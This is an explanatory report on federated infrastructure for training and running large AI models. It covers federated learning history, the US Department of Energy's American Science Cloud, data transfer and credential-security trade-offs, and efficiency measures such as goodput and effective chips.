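# Federated AI and data infrastructure for frontier-scale training and inference: performance trade-offs and security

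## What it means to federate data, computers and models

Federated AI infrastructure is the software, networks and agreements that let institutions train or run AI models together while each controls its own data, computers and rules. In the most common arrangement, each institution trains a copy of the same model on its own machines, sends the updated copy to a coordinating server, and gets back one model that combines all the updates. The training data, such as patient records, laboratory reports or bank transactions, stays at the institution that holds it. Google researchers coined the term federated learning in 2016 for training on phones, and the approach has since spread to hospitals, banks, supercomputer centres and owners of single graphics cards.

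### Training in one data centre

A neural network is a very large set of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The numbers are called weights, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA defines as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, but copies are large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes.

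Training improves the weights in small steps. In each step, the machine takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's predictions are (the loss), and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One step is w ← w − ηg, where w is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. A large language model, which learns to predict the next fragment of a text, takes many thousands of these steps.

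*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) divides the development of a language model into two phases. Pretraining builds a general model from scratch, or from a weak starting point, using a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a narrower purpose, usually with far less data. Some institutions take an intermediate approach and continue pretraining a finished open model on new documents. Inference means running the model to answer a prompt, without changing its weights. All of this work runs on accelerators, which are chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs).

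One accelerator is far too slow for pretraining a large model, so developers spread the work over thousands. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train at once, each on its own share of the data, and then synchronise. Developers usually synchronise at every step. The chips compute their gradients separately, average them over a fast network, and apply the same average to every copy, so the copies stay identical. When the model is too large for one chip, developers also use model parallelism, in which different chips hold different pieces of the model and exchange intermediate results within each step. In both schemes the next step waits for the slowest chip and for the network. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that these techniques assume accelerators of one kind,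 fast links and a single organisation in charge.

A gradient holds one number for every weight, so the gradient of the 70-billion-parameter model is again 140 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link between two institutions would take nearly two minutes to send it one way, and this delay would recur at every training step. Training across distant sites therefore depends on exchanging model updates less often or making them smaller.

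### From phones to institutions

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging. The aim was to improve phone keyboards and photo applications with what people type and photograph, without copying that material to a data centre. Phones were expected to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. In federated averaging, the server sends the current model to a random group of phones, each phone trains it for a while on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. Other researchers had already averaged separately trained models inside data centres, with 16 machines at most. The new elements were the far larger number of participants, their unequal amounts of unrepresentative data, and the slow connections.

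Their largest test already used a language model, with 4,950,544 parameters, to predict the next word in 10 million public posts from a social network. They grouped the posts by author to simulate more than 500,000 phones. Federated averaging reached 10.5% accuracy after 35 rounds of communication, while a baseline in which each phone sent back a single gradient per round needed 820.

Three years later, *Federated Machine Learning* (2019) carried the idea from devices to organisations, presenting this as an extension of Google's concept. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) supplied the names that the field still uses. Cross-device federated learning involves up to ten billion phones or sensors, most of which take part once and many of which drop out. Cross-silo federated learning involves some 2 to 100 organisations that are almost always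 available, can be addressed by name by the server, and can carry information over from one round to the next. These organisations may hold different kinds of records. For example, a bank and a shop in the same city may know different things about the same customers.

The federated models in daily use stayed small for years. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) counted more than thirty language models that Google had trained with federated learning and launched in Gboard, its phone keyboard, but acknowledged that the systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. The memory and speed of phones had become the main limit. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) found that the most prominent production systems were still cross-device.

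The idea spread to large language models once institutions with their own GPU clusters could take the place of phones and new algorithms such as DiLoCo let copies of a model train for many steps between exchanges. Kryś and colleagues estimate that this reduces synchronisation by up to a factor of 500. They also cite start-ups that had pretrained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. In 2026 Avraham and colleagues reported an open training run over the internet that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (word fragments). Pretraining on private data has moved more slowly. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, call it largely unexplored. Their method trains only the small component that joins the language model to the image encoder and leaves both of those frozen.

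### Four questions about control

Avent and colleagues defined federated learning by where the data are. Several parties train together under a central server, each party's raw data stay local, and only narrow updates leave. Google's keyboard no longer fits this definition. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which phones upload the training data themselves, in encrypted form. Hardware-isolated regions on Google's servers can decrypt the data only for programs named in a policy that the phone has checked before the upload. Google cannot read the data or use them for anything else as long as the hardware is secure, but the paper acknowledges that current hardware of this type has known weaknesses. Since 2024, Google's researchers have accordingly defined federated learning by participants' control over their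 data. Participants should decide who may use the data, for which computations, and how anonymous the results must be.

Control is also the better test for institutions. A federation is a set of sites under separate control that train, fine-tune or serve models together by agreed rules. The test is who controls the data, the machines, the weights and the rules. Control here means being able to refuse. A hospital, for example, controls its records if it can stop a training run from reading them. The rules determine which model the sites train, with which settings, who may join and who receives the result. Sites without a central server still need rules because, as Avent and colleagues observe, somebody must choose the model and the algorithm and find the fault when training goes wrong.

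| Arrangement | Data | Machines | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-silo federated learning | Each institution its own | Each institution its own | Usually every site receives the shared model | The institutions, by agreement |
| One company, several data centres | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Open participation over the internet | Often public text | Many separate owners | Depends on the project; often public or collective | The developers of the protocol, in some projects with the participants |
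| Shared platform for access only | Each user, until it sends something in | The host | The host or its supplier | The host |

Policy writing often conflates the middle two rows. Kryś and colleagues distinguish them by the number of parties and places involved. They call training distributed when one party coordinates many places, as OpenAI did for its model GPT-4.5, and decentralised when a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with many contributors. By their account, no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, so the label mostly describes an aim. Such a project is a federation because different parties own the machines, even if every participant trains on the same public text.

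If one firm trains a model in two cities, Avent and colleagues would count this as a federation, since their cross-silo category includes geographically separate data centres and they mention companies that cannot bring data from different regions together. By the test of control, it is ordinary multi-site training, because one party can permit or refuse everything. The firm may use the same algorithm as a group of hospitals would, but the security threats differ because neither data centre has a motive to sabotage the other's contribution or reconstruct its data. If the law lets a regional subsidiary keep its records from headquarters, control of the data is divided and there is a federation within the firm.

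A hospital that downloads an open model and tunes it on its own records can join a federation by sending the tuned weights to a server that merges them with those of other hospitals. If it works alone, it is not in a federation. It controls the data, the machines and its copy of the weights, subject only to the model's licence, and its tuning improves nobody else's model. Before joining, it would be sensible to ask whether the merged model would be better than the one it could make alone, which would need no contracts or coordination.

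A laboratory that sends prompts to another laboratory's model is harder to classify. The Albuquerque Journal reported a plan for up to 15,000 scientists, including some at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, to use OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The host has the machines and sets the terms. Outside scientists decide only what to type, and the host holds that text once it arrives. This pooled access is valuable, but the outside scientists neither train nor serve the model. Inference becomes federated when several institutions each run models on their own machines and answer one another's requests under common rules.

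*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that easily qualifies as federated. Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos each train on their own machines and exchange only weights, which are then averaged. Sandia Lab News, in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, presents the result as one model from data in three places. But all three laboratories belong to the US nuclear security complex, and Kotevska and colleagues warn that US Department of Energy laboratories share a security model and often software. The system's success is therefore weaker evidence that federation would work for competing firms or for hospitals in different countries.

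### Three reasons to federate

The strongest reason to federate is that some data is not allowed to move. Kotevska and colleagues list proprietary, export-controlled and classified material, and records under health-privacy or data-protection law. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describe the aim as sharing the model without sharing the data. They add that retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, is of limited use when the documents themselves are hard to share. Sandia's first set of internal text was about 150 million tokens, or less than a gigabyte, while the largest model listed has 70 billion parameters. Copying the weights therefore means moving hundreds of times more data than copying the text would. The laboratories send the weights because the text is restricted. This case calls for full cross-silo federated learning, in which each laboratory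 controls its own data and there is a check on what the weights might reveal.

Other data are too large to move. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of synchrotron beamlines, X-ray instruments that can produce terabytes in one experiment. Here the computation should go to the data, whoever owns them. A single institution that owns all the data needs multi-site training but not federation, while several owners who trust one another need a federation with lighter privacy controls. Moving the computation does not always reduce data transfer, however. Eight rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, send about 224 gigabytes in total to and from each site. With a 70-billion-parameter model the total is more than 2 terabytes, and shipping the data once might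 transfer less.

The third reason is that power and chips are dispersed. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Permits and grid connections on that scale are hard to get in one place. A company that owns all the sites will use distributed training. Where the chips have many owners, the options are open participation or an agreement between institutions, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* proposes such an agreement for pretraining on underused GPUs. The text can be public in both cases, so every site can receive a similar mixture of it. This removes the difficulty that McMahan and colleagues treat as central to federated learning, that each participant's data differ from everyone else's. However, open participation lets strangers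 contribute, so their work needs checking.

### Two meanings of "frontier-scale"

Much of the scientific-computing literature uses "frontier-scale" to describe runs on the leading supercomputers, one of which, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is named Frontier. Kotevska and colleagues apply the term to two deployments: the three nuclear security laboratories' work on models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model across four supercomputers. Companies and policy writers usually mean the largest and most capable models. Avraham and colleagues use this second sense when they say that frontier development, with models that reach into the trillions of parameters, is concentrated in the few groups able to assemble the necessary clusters.

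Running a system on a frontier-scale machine does not show that it can train a frontier-scale model. The laboratories' system runs on El Capitan, which ranked second in the world in June 2026 at 1.8 billion billion calculations per second, but the throughput that Kotevska and colleagues published is for an 8-billion-parameter model on at most 32 nodes (the separate computers within the machine). The run across four supercomputers used more than 1,700 GPUs, and Li and colleagues planned it as eight rounds of about 40 minutes each. Getting different chips, firewalls and job schedulers to work together is a real achievement, but these results do not test whether the method works for a model a hundred times larger. The server's memory requirement and the traffic between sites grow with the model, whatever the rank of the machine. Kotevska and colleagues expect the exchange of full weights to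 become impractical at a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each site would have to send 2 terabytes and receive 2 terabytes in every round.

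## Shared platforms for finding, reaching and moving data

Before sites can train a model together, they have to agree who may use which machines, find out what data exist, and bring the data and the computation to the same place. Many institutions do this by hand, emailing each partner and keeping a separate account at each computing centre. A shared data platform offers one login, one searchable catalogue, a transfer service and a standard way to start a job at another site. This makes a federated run much easier to organise, though the platform does not itself combine the sites' model updates.

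The US Department of Energy is building such a platform for its 17 national laboratories. It launched the American Science Cloud (AmSC) in October 2025. A month later, an executive order created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI, and AmSC became its layer for open science. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes a design that "federates rather than centralizes", so that AI jobs can run where instruments produce the data. The laboratories keep their own machines, accounts and datasets, but the department oversees them all and can set common rules.

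### One request, from login to log entry

A scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, might want to fine-tune an open model on X-ray images held by a laboratory in California. *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (Bard, 2026) describes the steps the platform is designed to carry out for her.

She first logs in with her Argonne account. The American Science Cloud (AmSC) redirects her browser to Argonne's login page, and Argonne confirms her identity to AmSC. Under this arrangement, called federated identity, each institution verifies its own staff and the others accept the result. AmSC's *Getting Started* guide lists direct logins for Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and SLAC. Staff at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest use a department-wide login, and anyone whose institution isn't listed applies for an AmSC account.

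Logging in proves who she is but doesn't give her access to computing time or models. AmSC awards these to projects, so she must ask to join one, and its lead researcher approves or rejects her request. If approved, she receives access tokens, strings of characters that her programs send to other services in place of a password.

Users can search the American Science Cloud's data catalogue to find datasets. According to its *Data Catalog* page, it is a catalogue of catalogues that holds descriptions of datasets and references to their locations, while the datasets stay with the laboratories that own them. Data stewards at each laboratory manage the entries. A second catalogue covers models.

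The platform then searches the participating sites for a suitable machine and moves the images to it. It submits the training job through the IRI API, which uses the same commands at every site to start and check jobs. The site's own scheduler still controls when the job runs. The platform also records the job's execution so that other researchers can trace which data and code produced the model.

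### Why the same schema can mean different things

The catalogue shows the scientist that two laboratories hold similar tables, but not whether the values in them mean the same thing. A schema lists the fields in a dataset and the type of each, such as a date or a decimal number. Two hospitals can have identical schemas, each with a decimal field for blood glucose, while one records milligrams per decilitre and the other millimoles per litre, which gives numbers about 18 times smaller. A reading of 5.5 is healthy in millimoles per litre but would be a medical emergency in milligrams per decilitre.

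A range check would catch that error, but differences in definition are harder to spot. One electricity company may record a power cut after one minute and another only after five, and both tables will look plausible. Federated training makes the problem worse because nobody sees the two tables side by side. The aggregator receives only weights, and the merged model may perform badly for no obvious reason.

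A data contract is an agreement between a dataset's producer and its users that specifies the unit and definition of every field, the share of values that may be missing, the update schedule, the permitted uses and the person responsible. It also sets how much notice the producer must give before changing anything. If a program can check the contract, each site can test its own data before training and refuse to start if a test fails. But a program cannot check whether staff applied a definition as written, so people who know the data still have to compare procedures.

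AmSC's catalogue will enforce a minimal schema on its entries, which helps people find data but is much less than a data contract. A test site for the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Energy Dataspace* goes further in one field by mapping data from power outages, smart meters and other sources to a shared vocabulary for electricity grids. Much work remains. Childers (2026), in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, estimates that the department's accelerators and X-ray sources have exabytes of data but only multiple petabytes of curated data (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes). Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that data anyone can download are not necessarily ready for AI, and that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard in the first year.

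### Globus, and a separate path for weights

Researchers can assemble similar infrastructure themselves. For their run across four supercomputers, Li and colleagues used two services from Globus, a non-profit operation at the University of Chicago that many research institutions already use to move files.

Globus Compute runs a function on a remote computer and returns the result. Each site runs an endpoint, a program that waits for tasks, requests compute nodes from the local scheduler and runs the tasks on them. In a sample configuration in the Department of Energy's *Globus Tools* (2026), each request is for one node for an hour, and at most ten requests can be active at once.

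Globus Compute limits the data in a task to 10 MB. That is enough for instructions and settings, but the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB. Li and colleagues therefore sent them through Globus Transfer, which moves large files between storage systems. Many supercomputer centres have dedicated machines for these transfers, so the traffic does not slow down the nodes that are training.

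A third tool, ProxyStore, connects the two paths by replacing the weights in a task with a short reference. The server sends the reference through Globus Compute, and when software at the receiving site first uses it, ProxyStore fetches the weights through Globus Transfer. The engine that launches training across many nodes accepts only shell commands and parallel-computing (MPI) jobs, so it cannot take the weights as an ordinary input. Li and colleagues therefore added a second engine at each site to put the files in place before training, and a third at the server to collect the trained weights.

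Globus did not remove the differences between sites. The researchers generally had to set up their own endpoint at each facility and log in with that facility's credentials, and some facilities do not accept outside credentials for starting a transfer or a job. Users also have to give Globus permission to manage data at a site. The University of Kentucky's instructions for its cluster have them do this after logging in through their home institution and choosing which identity to use with the cluster's storage.

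### How distance affects transfers

Li and colleagues also measured network round-trip times between their server at Argonne and the four supercomputers. A round trip took about 0.2 milliseconds to Polaris and about 0.3 to Aurora, both on the Argonne campus. It took 17 milliseconds to Frontier in Tennessee and 45 to Perlmutter in California.

Delay can slow even large file transfers, because a sender transmits only a limited amount of data before waiting for confirmation that earlier data arrived. Keeping a 100-gigabit-per-second link full over a 45-millisecond round trip requires about 560 MB in transit at any moment, compared with less than 4 MB on the Argonne campus. Long routes therefore need carefully configured software as well as fast cables.

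The four sites received a 250 MB model at similar speeds, since setting up the connection takes up much of the time in a small transfer. With a 13-billion-parameter model of 26 GB, the gap between the sites grew to nearly 200 MB per second. The two Argonne machines were the fastest, and Li and colleagues suspect that limited bandwidth on the route slowed transfers to Perlmutter. All the transfers went from the server to the sites, so they do not measure how fast the sites could send weights back. The researchers warn that speeds vary with congestion and time of day.

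Transfer time is file size divided by speed. The table compares a full 100-gigabit link, which carries 12.5 GB per second, with a link that achieves 200 MB per second. The lower speed is an illustrative assumption, since the measured figure is a difference between sites.

| What is sent | At 100 Gbit/s | At 200 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| A 26 GB model | 2 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| A 1-petabyte dataset | About 22 hours | About 58 days |

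### Copying, streaming or sending the model

The scientist at Argonne can copy the images from California once, read them over the network while the model trains, or send the model to California and train it there.

A copy is best when she will use the data many times, because training can then read from fast local storage. But the copy needs its own storage and protection, and it goes out of date when the original changes. The California laboratory also gives up much of its control, since it cannot be sure of getting a copy back.

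Streaming avoids a permanent second copy and lets training start at once. It works well if the job reads slowly or needs only part of the dataset. A job that reads 2,000 one-kilobyte text examples a second needs only 2 MB per second. If each example is a 10 MB image, the job needs 20 GB per second, which is more than a 100-gigabit link can carry, so the accelerators will sit idle. Each further pass over the data sends the same bytes again. A program that requests one record at a time from a distant site, with a 45-millisecond round trip, can read at most 22 records a second, so streaming software requests many records in advance. AmSC uses Globus for files and a separate system, EJFAT, for streams from instruments.

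For very large datasets, sending the model to the data usually moves the least data. A 26 GB model creates 52 GB of traffic per site in each round, so about 19,000 rounds would match the traffic from copying a petabyte once. At 200 MB per second, the transfers would take a little over four minutes per round. But this approach needs enough accelerators next to the data and an owner who will let outside code run on them. A laboratory with a powerful X-ray source and few GPUs may have to send its data elsewhere, or reduce them on site first and send only the useful part.

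### What runs in late 2026

Parts of AmSC are in use, but few people have access. According to its guide, access is limited to teams in the first phase of Genesis Mission awards that have approval for the Model Access Gateway, which offers commercial AI models as well as open models running on the department's supercomputers. By May 2026, according to Childers, researchers could also submit jobs remotely to the computing centres at Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The data catalogue is open to early users.

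Some services connected with the platform serve a wider group of users. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that users from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore already log in to Argonne's service for running open models with their home accounts. The data travel over ESnet, the department's research network, which links all 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that Lux, an Oak Ridge machine with more than 4,000 GPUs, is open to scientists and reserves half its time for Genesis work. Lux users can also store data in Oak Ridge's existing file system, which holds more than 600 petabytes.

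Much of the rest is unfinished. The FAQ describes the gateway as a way to run AI agents, discover data and evaluate models, but the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page lists all three as planned and not yet active. The *AmSC Inference Engine* page is a placeholder. In the American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*, the project team described the common job interface as a work in progress after almost two years of development.

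The common login was due within three months of the start, but it is not yet universal. Inder Monga, AmSC's deputy project lead, said in EIN Presswire's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* that the laboratories and facilities still required dozens of different login systems. Bard attributes many of the difficulties to policy and governance rather than technology, even though a single department oversees all the laboratories.

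The mission's funding is also uncertain. FedScoop reported in November 2026 that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and that industry partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support. Congress had not yet passed the mission's 2027 budget. A Senate draft included about $468 million across three offices of the department, and Gil said that funding was limiting the mission's impact.

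### Europe has more owners to bring together

The European Union faces a similar problem with many more parties. No single ministry owns all the machines or data, so more has to be settled by contract and law. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, has commissioned a federation platform to give researchers one login and one interface for machines in different countries. The platform resembles AmSC's login and job interface. The EU also supports common data spaces for sectors such as health and energy, in which organisations keep their own data and grant access under shared rules. These are closer to AmSC's catalogue and access rules.

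AI World's *EU AI development as a federated design problem* (2026) discusses another proposal, a shared European infrastructure on which companies could train a frontier model. Training such a model would probably take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk and requires more documentation and evaluation. On who must meet these requirements, the commentary cites research finding that participants and the central server share legal responsibility, and that a careless design leaves the division between them unclear.

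AI World concludes that the hardware is the easy part, because methods such as DiLoCo let distant machines train together with little communication. That is a fair conclusion about the algorithms, but Li and colleagues found that getting practical access to the machines still required custom engineering at every site. AmSC's slow progress on a common login suggests that governance is even harder.

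### What a stolen login can reach

With a common login, a thief who steals one account can reach whatever its owner can use at every participating laboratory, instead of at just one. But a common login also leaves staff with fewer passwords to reuse or lose, and when someone leaves, the home institution can close one account instead of relying on every partner to close its own.

The damage a stolen credential can do depends on what it gives access to. The Department of Energy's *OpenCode CLI* (2026) instructions for using a coding assistant with the Model Access Gateway tell users to save their personal access token in a settings file that loads whenever they open a terminal. Any program running under the user's account can read that file. A thief with the token could run the gateway's models and use up the project's allocation, but a token only for the gateway should not give access to the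 laboratories' file systems. A stolen Globus Compute credential is more dangerous because the thief can run code on a supercomputer and read any files its owner can read. A lead researcher's account carries a different risk, because a thief could use it to approve new project members.

Shared hubs concentrate the risk further. An intruder who controls the service that issues tokens could impersonate any user, and one who controls a popular model store could reach everyone who downloads from it. Hugging Face, where institutions around the world download models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion in July 2026.

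One defence is to issue tokens that allow a single action for a short time, such as reading one dataset for an hour. Limiting scope matters more than limiting time when the target is a set of model weights. At 200 MB per second, a thief could copy 720 GB in an hour, which is less than a thousandth of a petabyte dataset. Copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take only 12 minutes. A token for a training job should therefore not be able to read the weights of any other project.

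Short-lived tokens are awkward for federated training because a new round may have to start when nobody is there to log in. The usual solution is a service that holds a long-lived secret and issues a fresh token for each step. The American Science Cloud (AmSC) scheduled a token-minting service for August 2026, according to its *MyAmSC* page. Such a service needs the strongest protection because its secret can be used to issue every other credential.

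Separate access tiers limit the damage when other defences fail. The US standards agency NIST published guidance in 2024 that divides a supercomputing centre into zones for user access, management, computing and storage, with different protections for each. An attacker who breaks into a login machine should not be able to change the system's configuration. AmSC planned to add classification tags to its data catalogue in October 2026.

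The strictest separation is for nuclear weapons work. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* describes a classified cloud that the National Nuclear Security Administration built with Amazon Web Services. The cloud will host the agency's first Genesis projects inside the security boundary for classified information, so a stolen AmSC login should give no access to it. The separation also means that researchers on the open platform cannot search or train on anything in the classified cloud.

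## How the efficiency of a federated run is measured

The efficiency of a training run is the amount of useful learning it gets from the chips, time and money it uses. Researchers measure it in several ways because a federated run can do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, it can keep every chip busy while its model learns slowly, or learn well from each token while half its chips wait for the network.

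### Speed and busy chips

Throughput is the number of examples or tokens that a system processes per second. Li and colleagues measured it by running each of their four supercomputers for an hour on the same data. With 64 nodes, Aurora processed over 2,100 examples a second and Polaris about 250, but those nodes contain 768 GPUs on Aurora and only 256 on Polaris. Perlmutter's 80 GB GPUs were the fastest, each processing about 4.7 examples a second, compared with 2.7 on Aurora and about one on Perlmutter's 40 GB GPUs. The 40 GB GPUs had too little memory for the faster configuration, so each held a smaller part of the model and had to exchange more data with the others. A throughput figure therefore applies only to one model on one configuration. It also doesn't measure how much the model learns from each example.

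Scaling efficiency is the throughput of n nodes divided by n times the throughput of one node. At 100%, doubling the number of nodes doubles the throughput. Kotevska and colleagues report close to 100% for their 8-billion-parameter model on both AMD and Nvidia chips. But each test ran inside one site, so the results don't show the effect of the links between laboratories. A slow single-node result also raises the efficiency figure.

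Larger machines often process larger batches, which can reduce what the model learns from each token, so a run can scale almost perfectly and still produce a worse model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared ordinary data-parallel training with DiLoCo, which communicates less often. The quality of the data-parallel models fell quickly as the batch grew, while DiLoCo tolerated larger batches.

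Chip utilisation has two common meanings. Charles and colleagues use compute utilisation, the share of total time that goes to computing rather than communicating. Model FLOPs utilisation, a stricter measure, is the arithmetic that the model requires divided by the most the chips could do in the same time. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives a model FLOPs utilisation of 38% to 43% for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 GPUs. A run can spend 95% of its time computing and still reach only 40% on the stricter measure, so the two percentages are not comparable.

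### Goodput

Goodput is the share of allocated machine time spent on training steps that count. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, describe a broader version that Google uses for its own chips, which multiplies three fractions:

- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once.
- Runtime goodput is the share of that time that produces saved progress. If a machine fails 50 minutes after its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), those 50 minutes count for nothing.
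- Program goodput is the ideal running time of the computation divided by its actual running time.

The fractions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a job spends 90 minutes computing and 10 minutes loading data, for a runtime goodput of 90%. If better software halves the computing time, the job finishes in 55 minutes instead of 100 and the product of the three fractions rises, but runtime goodput falls to 82%.

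In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) use "goodput" more narrowly, to mean the share of allocated cluster time that goes to useful steps. This measure leaves out how efficiently each step uses the chips. It also differs from uptime, the share of time in which at least part of the system is training. In one simulation, uptime was 99% but goodput was 73%, because the system kept running with many chips missing.

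High goodput does not guarantee a good model. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. When the aggregator waited for all eight groups before each update, goodput was 84%. When it updated as soon as one group reported, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests, because the aggregator was combining too few updates at a time. Waiting slightly longer let more groups join each update, which raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%.

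### Traffic, time, quality and cost

Bytes sent per token trained measures how heavily a method uses the network. A site that downloads and uploads a 14 GB model once for every billion tokens it trains on moves 28 bytes per token. This average doesn't show peak traffic. DiLoCo cuts total traffic, but in its basic form every site still sends the whole model at once, so the peak stays the same. Training longer between exchanges also lowers the figure, even if the model then needs more tokens to reach the same quality.

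Time to a target loss is how long a run takes to reach a chosen loss on held-out data. It accounts for both speed and learning, but an easy target favours a method that improves quickly at first and then stalls. It also ignores resources, so a run with four times the chips may finish first while wasting most of them. Some researchers fix the time instead. Li and colleagues gave four federated algorithms 17,000 seconds each and compared the losses they reached.

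Comparing final quality at equal compute means training the same model on the same number of tokens with each method. A small difference in loss can correspond to a much larger difference in compute. At 2.4 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues found that eight copies synchronised every 30 steps ended with a loss 1.1% higher than data-parallel training. According to the curve they fitted to their data-parallel runs, data-parallel training would reach that higher loss with about 11% fewer parameters and 11% fewer tokens, which takes roughly 20% less computation.

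Comparing runs at equal compute also leaves out the work of finding good settings. DiLoCo adds a second learning rate, and Charles and colleagues tried five values of it for their smaller models. They found that the best value barely changed with model size once models were large enough, so developers can tune it on a small model with less compute.

Cost is the money spent on chips, electricity, network traffic and staff to reach a given quality. Chip-hours are a common substitute, but they leave out the staff. Li and colleagues had to coordinate extensively with the operators to reserve 64 nodes at all four supercomputers at once, and concluded that this process does not scale. The total cost also does not show whether it is split fairly, since a site with expensive chips may pay more than it gains.

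### Combining the measures

A simple formula combines the main losses:

useful work = chips × goodput × (tokens a centralised run needs ÷ tokens the federated run needs)

Both token counts are for training the same model to the same loss. The result is the number of effective chips, meaning how many perfectly used chips in one data centre would train the model in the same time.

Suppose four sites have 1,000 chips each. They lose 10% of their time waiting for one another, each site is available 95% of the time, and the federated run needs 10% more tokens. The run then has 4,000 × 0.90 × 0.95 ÷ 1.10, or about 3,100, effective chips.

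| Arrangement | Chips | Time left after waiting | Availability | Tokens needed | Effective chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites, where a failure stops only one | 4,000 | 90% | 95% | 110% | About 3,100 |
| Four sites, where any failure stops all | 4,000 | 90% | 81% | 110% | About 2,700 |
| One larger site | 2,000 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 1,900 |
| One of the four sites alone | 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 950 |

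The second row assumes the sites fail independently, so all four are available together only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time. The system's design can therefore reduce efficiency as much as the network does.

The federation in the first row has twice as many chips as the larger site and does about 1.6 times as much useful work. It would finish the same training in 61% of the time but use 22% more chip-hours. The federation is the better choice if the deadline matters most, and the larger site is better if chips are expensive. The federated run would lose its time advantage only if it needed at least 80% more tokens than the centralised run.

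The formula assumes that all chips are equally fast. If they differ, as on the four supercomputers, each site's chips should be weighted by their measured throughput on the model being trained. It's also easy to count a loss twice, because some goodput figures already account for time spent waiting for other sites. Finally, the formula treats every token as equally valuable, but a single site with 2,000 chips can train only on the data it is allowed to use, and adding chips won't give it examples that only another institution has.

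### Two baselines

Researchers can compare a federated run with a centralised run on all the data to measure how much is lost by keeping the data and machines apart. They can also compare it with each site training alone to measure what a site gains by joining.

When law or policy forbids pooling the data, the comparison with solo training matters most, because centralised training isn't an option. A hospital that learns its federated model is 3% worse than a centralised one still doesn't know whether to join the federation. Developers can still run the centralised comparison on public data to find out whether their method needs work.

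A fair baseline for a federated run is the best available centralised method. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's second optimiser helped even with a single copy of the model, where it saves no communication. At 10 billion parameters, one copy and two copies both reached a loss of 2.086, against 2.090 for ordinary data-parallel training. The gain came from the optimiser, which a single data centre could also use, so it is not evidence that splitting the run improved the model.

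A fair solo baseline starts from the same model as the federation, uses the computing the site would have contributed, and is tuned with the same effort. The test should include the site's own tasks, since those are usually why it would join.

The results from the four supercomputers do not provide this baseline. Li and colleagues assigned a different group of chemistry tasks to each machine and found that the global model always had a lower loss than the four local ones. But each local model was a copy of the shared model after a period of training on one machine's tasks, and they tested it on all 14 tasks. Polaris, for example, had only about 78,000 of the 3.3 million examples, all on predicting molecular properties, and its local model did poorly across the whole chemistry test. A laboratory interested only in molecular properties would want to know whether a model trained alone on those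 examples would predict those properties better than the global model, and the experiment did not test this.

### Common traps

Published running times often leave out queueing. Training across the four supercomputers took a little over five hours, on machines the researchers had reserved. In Polaris's records, jobs of 64 nodes or more waited a median of over 100 hours to start. Without a reservation, the wait for Polaris alone could have been nearly 20 times as long as the training.

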